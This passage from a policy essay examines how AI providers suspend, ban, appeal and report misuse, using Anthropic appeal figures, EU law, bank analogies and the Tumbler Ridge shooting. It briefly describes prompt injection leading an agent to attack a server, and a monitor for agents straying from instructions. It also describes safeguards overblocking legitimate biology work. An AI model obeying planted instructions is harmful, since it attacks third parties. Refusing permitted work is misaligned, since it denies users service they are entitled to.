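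Closure can also extend to other Google services. A developer who lost an email account and stored documents over a misunderstood API request would suffer far more than one who lost only access to the model. A company that sells many products should be slow to cut a customer off from the others unless the customer is misusing those too.

### Stopping an agent midway through a task

Stopping an agent can leave a task half done, unlike refusing a chatbot request. For example, the agent may already have deleted a company's old database but not finished writing the new one.

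OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to the company's monitor for agents that stray from their instructions, explains that stopping a conversation doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. An alert that marks the request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered a block. The customer's own software may still be carrying out earlier commands, so it has to stop sending further actions and must not retry the job automatically. A sanction for misuse would face the same difficulties.

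The API offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that ChatGPT users, however, can sometimes read the monitor's findings, compare them with what they wanted and let the agent continue. On mobile, or with zero data retention, they may get no detailed explanation and be unable to resume.

When a provider suspects misuse, it shouldn't let the suspected user decide whether the agent continues. The provider also needs to stop more than one conversation. In the GTG-10007 espionage operation, for example, ending a single session would have left many other agents running. To stop all the activity, the provider would cancel scheduled runs, end the subagents and cut the agent's access to connected apps. If the agent runs on the provider's own cloud computer, the provider should save a copy of the machine before shutting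 it down.

When the evidence is weak, it is best to stop the agent just before an irreversible step, such as deleting files or sending money. The customer then loses some time but still has a working system. If the agent is inside a victim's network, it is a mistake to wait for a convenient stopping point, because completing the task is what harms the victim. Malware the agent has already installed will keep working after the agent is stopped, so the provider also has to warn the victim.

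### Whether warnings and suspensions change behaviour

Most of the evidence on warnings comes from social media. *Short of Suspension*, by Yildirim and colleagues, describes a preregistered experiment on Twitter. In July 2020, the researchers chose about 4,300 users who had posted hateful language and who followed someone Twitter had recently suspended. They divided these users into a control group and six groups that each received a different message. Every message said that Twitter had suspended the account the user followed, probably for hateful language, and added a warning, for example that the same could happen to them.

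The warned users reduced their hateful tweets by up to 10% over the next week. Politely worded warnings reduced them by up to 15% or 20%, according to Salon's *Researchers have found a simple way to reduce online hate speech* (2021). These figures are maximums, so the average warning presumably had a smaller effect. But the researchers were strangers with no power to suspend anyone, and a warning from the company that controls the account ought to be more effective.

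Twitter tested a gentler measure, a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive tweet before they posted it. In a randomised trial, the group that received prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group.

Removing a harmful post may do little to reform its author. In another Twitter experiment, researchers reported randomly chosen hateful posts, which made the company more likely to remove them. The users who wrote the posts were just as likely to post hate again, but the people they had attacked became more active on the site. For AI providers, this suggests that blocking harm can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the offender's behavior.

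Evidence on bans is less clear. When Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, many of their users left the site, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. But Reddit didn't choose the forums at random. Yildirim and colleagues also warn that banned users may move to more radical platforms, so a ban can improve one site without improving the internet as a whole.

These findings probably apply best to AI customers who are careless, curious or angry. Asking an agent to send abusive messages to a former partner is fairly similar to posting abuse on Twitter, and a warning sent promptly might make the person stop. A spy or professional fraudster acts deliberately and will take the same warning as a sign to change accounts. Even a 20% reduction leaves four-fifths of the harm, which may be tolerable for rude messages but not for attacks on hospitals.

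A warning also needs to specify what the person did wrong. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complains of getting a cyber-abuse warning without learning which prompt caused it. The developer was doing ordinary work on features such as logins and backups, and didn't know what to avoid in future. If that account is accurate, the warning burdened the developer and couldn't have improved anyone's behaviour.

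### A penetration tester without proof of authority

Suppose a freelance security tester asks an agent to find a flaw in a company's login server and use it to break in. The tester says the company has agreed but provides no evidence. OpenAI requires its vetted cyber customers to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. This requirement is hard to apply here because a thief would also claim to have permission.

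A provider could respond in stages:

1. Refuse the break-in but continue with safer work, such as explaining how to fix the flaw. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* draws a similar line between work that has legitimate defensive uses and work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Approval can unlock only the first kind.
2. Ask for proof. A signed contract is easy to forge, so a better test is to have the company place a short code on the server or in its domain records, which only someone who controls the system can do.
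3. If no proof arrives, keep offensive work blocked on that account. The tester may well be honest, and nothing yet justifies a ban.
4. If the agent is already inside the server, pause it immediately and contact the owner through an address found independently.
5. If the owner says there was no permission, ban the account and look for others belonging to the same person.

The code in the second step could take minutes, although it wouldn't settle cases where several companies share one server. Existing programmes are slower, partly because they look more at who the tester is than at the particular test. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest tier of its cyber programme within two days, and Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports getting approval a few days after registering. For the tier that covers authorised attacks,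 Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but is currently missing that target because of high demand. Individuals can't apply for this tier, so a freelancer with a one-week contract would have to do the work by hand or use another company's model.

When a vetted tester misbehaves, the provider can withdraw their special access instead of banning them. Anthropic may reduce or withdraw access to its cyber programme if it sees activity that violates its policies. Losing OpenAI's trusted access doesn't delete the customer's account or chats. Withdrawing special access is a natural first penalty for a doubtful case, since the customer keeps everything an ordinary user has.

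### One employee in a company of 5,000

Suppose one employee at a company with 5,000 seats uses the company's account to write phishing emails. If the provider suspends that account, the other 4,999 people lose access because of something they didn't do.

Similar suspensions have happened on a smaller scale. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentinian financial technology company, cutting staff off from important workflows and data. Tom's Hardware reports that access returned after 15 hours. Belo therefore lost about 900 account-hours, and the larger company would lose 75,000 from the same mistake. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, by alpinisme, says that about 70 colleagues at an agricultural technology company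 received suspension emails at the same time, and that even the company's administrators had no warning.

The provider should begin by suspending only the employee involved and telling the company's security team, who may know whether the employee or a thief was using the login. If the misuse came through an API key, the company can replace the key. The provider can widen the suspension to a team if the misuse continues, and to the whole company if its managers are directing the misuse or ignoring repeated notices. It should also check that the administrator who receives the notice isn't the offender.

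This works only if the provider can separate one user from the rest. If all 5,000 people share an API key and the company sends no safety identifiers, the provider may have to cut off everyone to stop an urgent attack. Anthropic lets large customers assign its cyber permissions to particular roles or workspaces, which also makes it easier to withdraw a permission from one group. Customers on its Team plans can't divide access this way.

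A threshold based on the total number of flags would punish large customers for their size. If each honest user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false flag in a given week, a company with 5,000 users will average five false flags a week, while one with 50 users will average one every 20 weeks. Providers should adjust for the number of users and check whether the flags come from one person or are scattered across the company.

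### How banks limit, close and drop accounts

Banks can also act without closing an account, by holding a payment, capping transfers or withdrawing one service, such as sending money abroad. British rules put time limits on some of these holds. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay a payment for up to four business days. A bank that suspects money comes from crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to move it. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally blocks the payment for another 31 days.

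An AI provider's temporary suspension has no such legal limit, so the provider should set its own. Otherwise the suspension can become a ban because nobody reviews it.

American bank examiners expect banks to have criteria for closing accounts after repeated suspicious activity reports, but filing a report doesn't oblige a bank to close the account. Banks sometimes drop a whole category of customers instead of judging each one, a practice called de-risking. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of firms that sent money to Somalia. The bank had handled a large share of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home to their families, and most of those people had done nothing wrong.

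The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that money-transfer firms, charities working abroad and some foreign banks were among those most affected by de-risking. Profit was an important cause. A bank that earns $1,000 a year from a customer but has to spend $3,000 checking them will want the customer to leave, even if they are probably honest. The customer may then turn to a less careful company or to cash, where the authorities can see less.

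AI providers have the same incentive with freelance security testers and small biology laboratories, which need a lot of checking and may not spend much. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 block such a large fraction of dual-use biology requests that the company doesn't recommend the models for professional biology research. This is much milder than losing a bank account, because biologists can still use the models for other work and an Opus model can answer many of the blocked questions. But it has the same basic defect, because the restriction depends on the subject of the work and honest biologists can't get it lifted by showing they can be trusted.

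### Banning now or watching longer

Sometimes the police want a suspicious bank account to stay open so that they can follow the money. FinCEN's 2007 guidance says the request should be in writing, come from a supervisor or prosecutor, and state its purpose and duration, which should be no more than six months. The bank still decides whether to agree. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 gives banks some legal protection when they keep an account open at the authorities' request.

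AI providers can have similar reasons to wait. Watching an account may reveal who else is involved, which tools they use and whom they plan to attack. Suppose a spam group has 50 accounts and the provider has found 10. If the provider bans those 10 today, the group can move its work to the other 40 with little disruption. If the provider instead watches for five days, finds all 50 and bans them together, the group might need 20 days to rebuild. In a 30-day month, it would be active for 10 days, five before the ban and five after rebuilding.

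The calculation is very different when most of the harm happens early. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. If the provider had watched for five days before acting, it would have let the whole theft go ahead. It would also have been running the model that carried out the theft, which is a heavier responsibility than a bank usually has for a payment that passes through it.

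A better option for an AI provider is to keep the account open but refuse the harmful steps. The provider can then keep recording what the operators ask for and which other accounts they turn to, while the agent does nothing useful for them. The refusals may alert the operators. Quietly giving them worse answers would hide the provider's suspicion for longer, but an innocent customer would unknowingly rely on bad work, so the provider would need very strong evidence first.

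Police who only want evidence of past activity don't need the account to stay open, since they can ask the provider to preserve the account's records while they seek a warrant. A request to keep the account open makes sense only if future activity would reveal something important and the provider can prevent serious harm in the meantime. The request should also be in writing and have an end date, following FinCEN's example, so that someone has to decide again whether the monitoring is still worthwhile.

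## Notice, appeals and wrongful bans

A wrongly sanctioned customer can't correct the mistake without knowing what the provider thinks they did. An agent's owner may not know anything happened. If text planted on a web page caused the agent to attack a stranger's server, the owner can explain this only if the provider identifies the session and the action.

### What to tell a sanctioned customer

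OpenAI says in its help pages that the notice of an account closure will include the reason and the next steps. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users with its reasons and "may reassess" a decision if they appeal.

OpenAI asks people who appeal a warning or account closure to describe the relevant activity, say why the decision was wrong, and give the dates of any suspected break-in. This is difficult if the notice names only a broad policy.

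The argument against giving specific reasons is that offenders learn from them. If a provider tells an offender that their laptop matches a banned user's, the offender will get another laptop.

Most of that danger comes from explaining how the provider detected the activity, and a notice can leave that out. Suppose a notice reads, "On 12 March your agent tried 400 passwords on this server, and we found no sign of permission." An attacker already knows what the agent did, but an honest penetration tester learns that the provider needs proof of permission. The notice does reveal which attack the provider detected, so if there were several, it should name only the clearest one.

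A provider can tell a sanctioned user which rule it applied, what activity prompted the sanction and when, how long the sanction lasts, whether software decided alone, and how to appeal. It can keep its scores, thresholds and linking clues secret. If it bans someone because of a link to another account, it should say so. For example, the notice could say, "We think you are a person we banned in May." A flatmate or colleague mistaken for that person could then contest the ban without learning which clue connected them.

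Providers should notify a customer before imposing a sanction if the response can wait, and immediately afterward if an agent is attacking someone. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic changed its policy in June 2026 so that some consumers whose accounts it has flagged, but not banned, can verify their identity and appeal. This lets them make their case before they lose access. But verifying a customer's identity doesn't by itself resolve a dispute about what their agent did.

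### Who looks again

At Anthropic, a banned user logs in to reach the appeal form, and the Safeguards team investigates the appeal. The same team designs the company's detection systems, so it knows them well but may trust them too much. OpenAI said in its report for 2024 that a person reviews appeals against closed accounts. A reviewer is more likely to notice a mistake if they had no part in the original decision and can see the customer's reply as well as the log.

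Careful review of appeals takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At 20 minutes each, FinCEN's figure per case, reviewing them would occupy about 150 people full-time. Software can sort the appeals, but if it also rejects them, it may repeat the error that led to a wrongful ban.

Anthropic has a financial reason to avoid banning customers lightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports the company's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. That incentive protects large customers best, because carefully reviewing an account on a cheap plan could cost more than a month's subscription.

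### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

The table combines the updates Anthropic published in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last three columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
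| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose about eightfold, but reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become better at finding them, or one faulty rule may have caught many people who then got their accounts back. It's unclear which of these happened, because Anthropic doesn't break down the totals by the reason for the ban. The new identity checks can't explain much of the rise, since they began only in mid-June and were for people who hadn't been banned.

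新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report, treats the low success rate as evidence that appeals are almost useless. This assumes that most people who appeal are genuine, heavy users. If most were resellers or spammers, rejecting nine appeals in ten would be correct. The report also describes widespread anger among developers, but complaints don't measure how often Anthropic is wrong.

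### Why appeals don't give the error rate

In the last row, 42,000 is 0.37% of 11.4 million. This percentage would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned person appealed and won.

Let *w* be the share of bans that are wrongful, *a* the share of wrongly banned people who appeal, and *r* the share of their appeals that succeed. If reviewers never restore a guilty account, then

reversals / bans = *w* × *a* × *r*,

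and therefore

*w* = (reversals / bans) / (*a* × *r*).

Anthropic publishes reversals and bans, but nobody knows *a* or *r*. Different guesses give very different answers for the first half of 2026:

| Wrongly banned people who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Implied share of bans that are wrongful | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.37% | 42,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 3.7% | 420,000 |
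| 5% | 25% | 29% | 3.4 million |

Even 42,000 isn't a firm minimum, because reviewers may restore some guilty accounts or reverse bans from an earlier period.

Innocent people may not appeal because they miss the email, switch to another chatbot or assume they will lose. Some may also fear a further penalty, since OpenAI warns that misusing its complaints process can lead to action. When people do appeal, the reviewer may see only what the first decision-maker saw. If a client gave a penetration tester permission over the phone, the reviewer won't see that in the log.

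Disposable accounts distort the figures in the other direction, because they can make wrongful bans of ordinary people look rarer than they are. If software had created 10.9 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts, and all 42,000 reversals were among the 500,000 that belonged to ordinary people, Anthropic would have been wrong in at least 8.4% of its bans on ordinary people, although reversals would still be 0.37% of all bans.

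Reversal rates at other online services are also hard to interpret on their own. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of very large services' own reports for the second half of 2025, found that the services reversed their original decisions, at least in part, in 39% of the complaints they decided. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. These complaints are about removed posts and products as well as closed accounts, and the services don't all count complaints in the same way, so the gap doesn't show that SHEIN's original decisions were ten times as bad as YouTube's.

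A provider could measure wrongful bans much better by re-examining a random sample:

1. Draw the sample from all bans, including those nobody appealed, and save the evidence before the usual deletion date.
2. Take extra cases from paid and long-standing accounts, so that disposable ones don't fill the sample.
3. Mix in accounts that the provider investigated and cleared, and hide the original decisions from the reviewers.
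4. Have two people judge each case separately, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Ask the customer for an explanation where the log leaves doubt.
6. Publish the error rate for each reason for banning, with its margin of error.

If a simple random sample of 1,000 bans contained 30 wrongful ones, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a range of about 2.1% to 4.3%. Applied to 11.4 million bans, that range gives roughly 240,000 to 485,000 wrongly banned people or organisations, assuming one account each. This is still a wide range, but it is far narrower than the one the appeal figures allow. Two reviewers spending 20 minutes each on every case would need under 700 hours in total. They could still both make the same mistakes, which is why the fifth step matters.

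### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services handle illegal content and breaches of their own terms. Together with the GDPR, it gives some banned customers the right to be told why they were banned and to have the decision reconsidered.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Hosting services, which store information for their users | Clear and specific reasons when they suspend or close an account over a user's content |
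| DSA, Article 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public | A free complaints system, open for at least six months, in which software alone doesn't decide |
| DSA, Article 21 | Online platforms | Cooperation with an independent dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding |
| DSA, Article 23 | Online platforms | Suspension, after a warning, of people who frequently post obviously illegal content |
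| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies that make important decisions about people by software alone | In most cases, a human review and a chance to contest the decision |

*Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) explains that the reasons under Article 17 must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, and how to seek redress. Software may write the reasons, and they must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which seems to leave room to keep a threshold secret.

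A provider doesn't have to give an explanation if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, commercial and high-volume, such as posts from a spam network. Husovec notes that war propaganda usually wouldn't qualify for the second exception, because it isn't commercial.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, *Internal complaint-handling system*, expressly covers suspended and closed accounts, but only on online platforms. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) defines an online platform as a service that distributes information from its users to the public. This definition easily covers ChatGPT's public store of custom chatbots, but not a coding agent working in a company's private files.

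The providers' reports reflect that uncertainty. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but doesn't list the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. A business that runs its agents through the API may therefore have the weakest claim to these rights, even though it may have the most to lose from a ban. Husovec partly agrees with those who want the strongest procedures for the most severe measures, such as closing an account, but the DSA varies its duties mainly by the type and size of service.

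The reports are also a poor source of error rates. OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, so its suspension total doesn't show how many people lost access. In the accuracy section of its 2024 report, OpenAI described its reviewer training and a 42% improvement in a content classifier, but gave no error rate for closed accounts.

The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, by January 2027. ChatGPT's search function alone had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

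The classification clearly covers search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is not yet known whether the chat function will be designated separately. They note that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. If regulators accept that wrongful bans are such a risk, these researchers could carry out the random re-review.

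#### Automated decisions and outside review

The GDPR may help where the DSA doesn't, because it isn't limited to platforms. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A ban might qualify if it takes away a tool that a freelancer's income depends on, though the loss of a throwaway account probably doesn't. A company that justifies such automated decisions by its contract with the customer, or by the customer's consent, must still let the customer obtain a human review, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR protects individuals, so a banned company can't claim this right.

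For a ban to count as a human decision, a person has to do more than approve the software's choice. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. OpenAI's 2024 report says that people typically judge individual violations, while software tracks the account's history and can close the account. A court might see that as a human decision or an automated one, depending on how much the reviewers considered.

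In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data. If the company objects because of trade secrets, it must let a regulator or court weigh the person's interest in an explanation against its own interest in secrecy. So a provider can't refuse to give any explanation just by saying its detection methods are confidential.

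Outside review under the DSA has worked poorly for suspended accounts so far. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions on social media. In the great majority, the platforms didn't supply the content the Centre needed. It reviewed fewer than 150 cases properly and disagreed with the platform in 35% of them. That share is worrying, but the sample is small and includes only people who complained and whose platform supplied the content.

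When a platform supplies no evidence, the Centre usually decides for the user by default. These default decisions made up 72% of its total. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided, but many of those losses may reflect missing evidence rather than wrong decisions by the platforms.

The Centre doesn't handle disputes about AI services, and its decisions take 65 days on average, which is too long for a business whose agents have stopped working.

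### Closed bank accounts

British law now gives many bank customers clearer rights than AI customers have. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account, with a specific explanation and information about how to complain. There are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. Customers can take a complaint to the independent Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

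Customers in the United States have no comparable general right to be told the reasons. An executive order of August 2025 directed regulators to stop banks from dropping customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. In October 2025 two regulators proposed to stop pressing banks to close accounts over the harm a customer might do to the bank's reputation. These measures limit the grounds for closing an account but don't ensure that the customer is told the reason.

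Bank complaint figures, like Anthropic's appeal figures, are limited because they include only people who complain. The law forbids banks to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. AI providers mostly don't face this restriction, so a provider that gives no reasons has usually chosen to withhold them.

Ninety days' notice would be absurd when an agent is breaking into a hospital's network, but reasonable when a provider has only decided that a small biology laboratory costs too much to check. The laboratory could use the time to move its work to another model.

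### Restoring an agent and its work

Suspending a whole business's access, as Anthropic mistakenly did to Belo, can disrupt far more than its use of a chatbot. Anthropic now lets members of a paused organisation request a review from the screen they see when they log in, but this helps only if someone logs in. An agent running overnight can't respond to a suspension email, so the provider should also return an error that the customer's software can recognise, with a case number and an instruction to stop safely.

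Banned customers may be unable to restart an agent from the data they can export, because the agent can also depend on saved memory, scheduled jobs and connections to other services. The provider should keep these intact until the appeal is over, even if the agent stays switched off. A bank has to return an innocent customer's money when it closes an account, and the provider should take similar care with a customer's unfinished work.

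A successful appeal is also useless if the provider can't reverse the ban. OpenAI can't currently unblock a single safety identifier, the code an app's maker assigns to a user. If OpenAI blocks someone who uses a tutoring app, that person may have no OpenAI account and be able to appeal only to the app's maker. The maker can't see all of OpenAI's evidence, and it may risk its own access by giving an offender a new identifier. OpenAI should be able to remove such blocks itself before it relies on them as a penalty.

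When a provider reverses a wrongful ban, it should restore access, remove the false finding from the account's history, lift any bans on linked accounts that were based on that finding, and refund the time the customer paid for but couldn't use. It should also look for other people wrongly banned because of the same error. If a faulty rule banned 1,000 accounts and 35 of their owners appealed, correcting only those 35 would leave 965 innocent customers locked out.

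## Reporting to police and sharing with other companies

A ban cuts a customer off from one provider, but they can still carry out planned violence or use passwords they have stolen. The provider may need to tell the police, the victim or another company. American law specifies when banks must report a suspected crime, but AI providers mostly decide for themselves when to report, except on a few subjects such as child abuse images.

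### When an American bank must report

According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or someone is using the transaction to hide criminal money.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules, for example by structuring.
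- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or isn't what this customer would normally do, and the bank has looked into it without finding a reasonable explanation.

The rule also covers attempted transactions. Because it includes "reason to suspect", a bank can break it by overlooking obvious signs, even if none of its staff were suspicious.

A bank usually has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it has no suspect, but when a crime needs urgent attention, it must also phone law enforcement immediately. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, gives an ongoing violation as an example in its version of the rule.

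The bank may not tell the customer about the report. If someone subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to hand it over and must inform FinCEN. The law protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over making a report or keeping it secret from the customer.

American law does not protect AI providers as broadly when they report a user to the police. Keeping the report secret from the user would often achieve little, because a banned user already knows something is wrong.

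### Crying wolf

Financial firms filed about 4.6 million SARs in the year to September 2023, according to FinCEN. The police can't investigate each one, so they mostly search the reports for a suspect's name to see what banks have noticed. Criminal investigators at the US tax service say that the main suspect appears in some Bank Secrecy Act filing in most cases they recommend for prosecution, though these filings include routine cash reports. In the 2018 survey, only about 4% of SARs led to a follow-up from law enforcement, but most big cases may still involve a report.

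Recent changes mostly aim to reduce this paperwork. In October 2025, FinCEN told banks that filing a SAR doesn't oblige them to separately review whether the suspicious activity has continued. A Senate bill introduced the same month would raise the SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 and the cash report threshold from $10,000 to $30,000.

The economist Előd Takáts modelled over-reporting in a 2007 paper on "crying wolf". In the model, a bank has some idea how likely a customer is to be laundering money but can't prove it to the government, which sees only whether the bank reported. A simplified version shows what penalties do. Let *p* be the bank's estimate that the customer is a launderer, *c* the cost of a report, *q* the chance that the authorities later discover laundering the bank kept quiet about, and *F* the fine. Staying silent costs the bank *p* × *q* × *F* on average, so it reports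 when

*p* > *c* / (*q* × *F*).

Suppose a report costs $1,000 and *q* is 10%. If the fine is $1 million, the bank reports anyone it thinks is more than 1% likely to be a launderer. Raising the fine to $100 million lowers the threshold to 0.01%, and the bank may report almost every unusual payment.

Suppose the police can investigate 1,000 reports a year. Under the smaller fine, banks send 1,000 reports, 60 of them about real launderers, and the police find all 60. Under the larger fine, banks send 100,000 reports, 95 of them about real launderers. If the police can't tell strong reports from weak ones and pick 1,000 at random, they will find about one launderer. The numbers are invented, but they show how banks can report more criminals while the police catch fewer.

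Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report so that they hold back weak ones. The problem is somewhat smaller in practice than in the model, because real SARs include a written explanation that helps the police choose among them. An archive of reports can also be useful even if most of its entries are not, but this is a much weaker justification for AI reports, since a permanent police file on everyone who once typed something alarming about guns would be a serious intrusion. AI providers should therefore send only reports that are worth acting on when they arrive.

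Even a large number of reports can be useless if they leave out key details. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the American clearing house for child abuse reports had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, mostly from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected for training models. The clearing house couldn't act on Amazon's reports because the company didn't say where the material came from.

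### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police. According to The Next Web (2026), some recommended doing so, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

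The user opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI found the second account only after the police released her name, and then shared it with them.

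The ban therefore stopped OpenAI from seeing what the user did on the first account but did not reduce any danger she posed. A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) can keep the account open and continue monitoring it, whereas an AI provider that bans a possibly violent person and tells nobody may leave no one monitoring that person.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's vice-president for global policy wrote to the Canadian government 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). In the letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses. OpenAI also said that it had revised its criteria for referrals "several months ago" and that, under the new criteria, it would refer the account it had banned in June.

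If that timing is right, OpenAI had probably loosened its criteria before the attack but hadn't applied the new ones to this earlier ban. Diab says in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that OpenAI agreed in March to review past cases. Any provider that lowers its threshold for referrals should review its past cases immediately, starting with recent bans for violence, while it still has the logs.

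In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI published its criteria for notifying the police. It does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is close to the wording it gave for its 2025 criteria. The main difference is that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the case.

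This is a sensible change, since someone can be dangerous without describing a complete plan to a chatbot. But it gives reviewers more discretion, so outsiders can't easily tell from the published wording which cases OpenAI will report.

#### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and another 30 people who were at the school sued in September. Both groups allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September plaintiffs also allege that the department in charge of public relations overruled the investigators. Bond quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who denies that the head of that department took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it.

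British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company turned down the province's request for the conversations. OpenAI wants the earlier cases heard in British Columbia instead of California, partly because many of the witnesses and records are there. No court has tested the allegations, and it is uncertain whether OpenAI had any legal duty to report, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*. Without the conversations, the public can't judge whether the decision not to report was reasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time.

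The lawsuits could have much the same effect as the fines in Takáts's model. If courts make OpenAI pay for not reporting, while a mistaken report costs it almost nothing, it will have good reason to report much weaker cases.

#### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI said in October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It has around a billion users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million people, or about two a day. OpenAI is clearly not yet over-reporting on the scale that banks do.

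Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. A rise in referrals could mean that OpenAI found more danger, lowered its threshold or gained users. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including the missing details.

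OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so this referral came before the quarter that OpenAI was describing.

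His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators couldn't tell whether he had raised the subject himself or was answering ChatGPT's questions. A referral should include enough of both sides for the police to judge this.

### What an agent's log adds

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had to predict what a person would do from what she wrote. An agent's log can also record actions already taken, such as copying a company's customer database without permission. In such a case, the provider doesn't have to predict whether anyone will act.

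An agent's actions can also reveal details that a conversation leaves out. Suppose a user talks vaguely about getting even with a former manager. If the user's agent then finds the manager's home address, orders ammunition and books a hotel nearby, the log contains a likely target, means and date. Each action could be innocent, but together with the threat they make a much stronger case for calling the police.

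The referral should state what the agent did, what prompted each step, and how sure the provider is that the account holder intended it, because someone who stole the account or text planted in material the agent read may have been responsible. For example, "This account's agent entered the server at 14:10" is a safer statement than "this customer hacked the server".

Speed also matters more with agents. OpenAI had eight months between the ban and the attack, but an agent can finish a theft in hours. A provider that sends every case through several rounds of review before telling anyone will often report damage it could have limited.

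### Canada's Bill C-34

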